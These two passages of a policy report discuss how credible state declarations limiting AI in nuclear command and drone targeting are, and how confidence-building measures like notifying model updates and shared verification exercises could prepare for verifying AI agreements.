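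Declarations are most believable when a government would want to keep the promise anyway. Few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, and Lonergan finds that both Washington and Beijing worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions. This self-interest makes the 2024 statement more credible than its wording alone would. The argument is much weaker for drones, because an army whose radio links are jammed gains a great deal by letting its drones choose their own targets. It could also fail for nuclear weapons in a crisis if leaders came to believe they would have no time to order retaliation.

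Confidence-building measures can also help prepare for verification. If A gave B notice of its updates, B could match most changes in the hash to a planned patch and concentrate on the few it could not explain. Panda and McKeon recommend starting technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles and keep revising its results, and could begin with unofficial exercises that each country runs in parallel.
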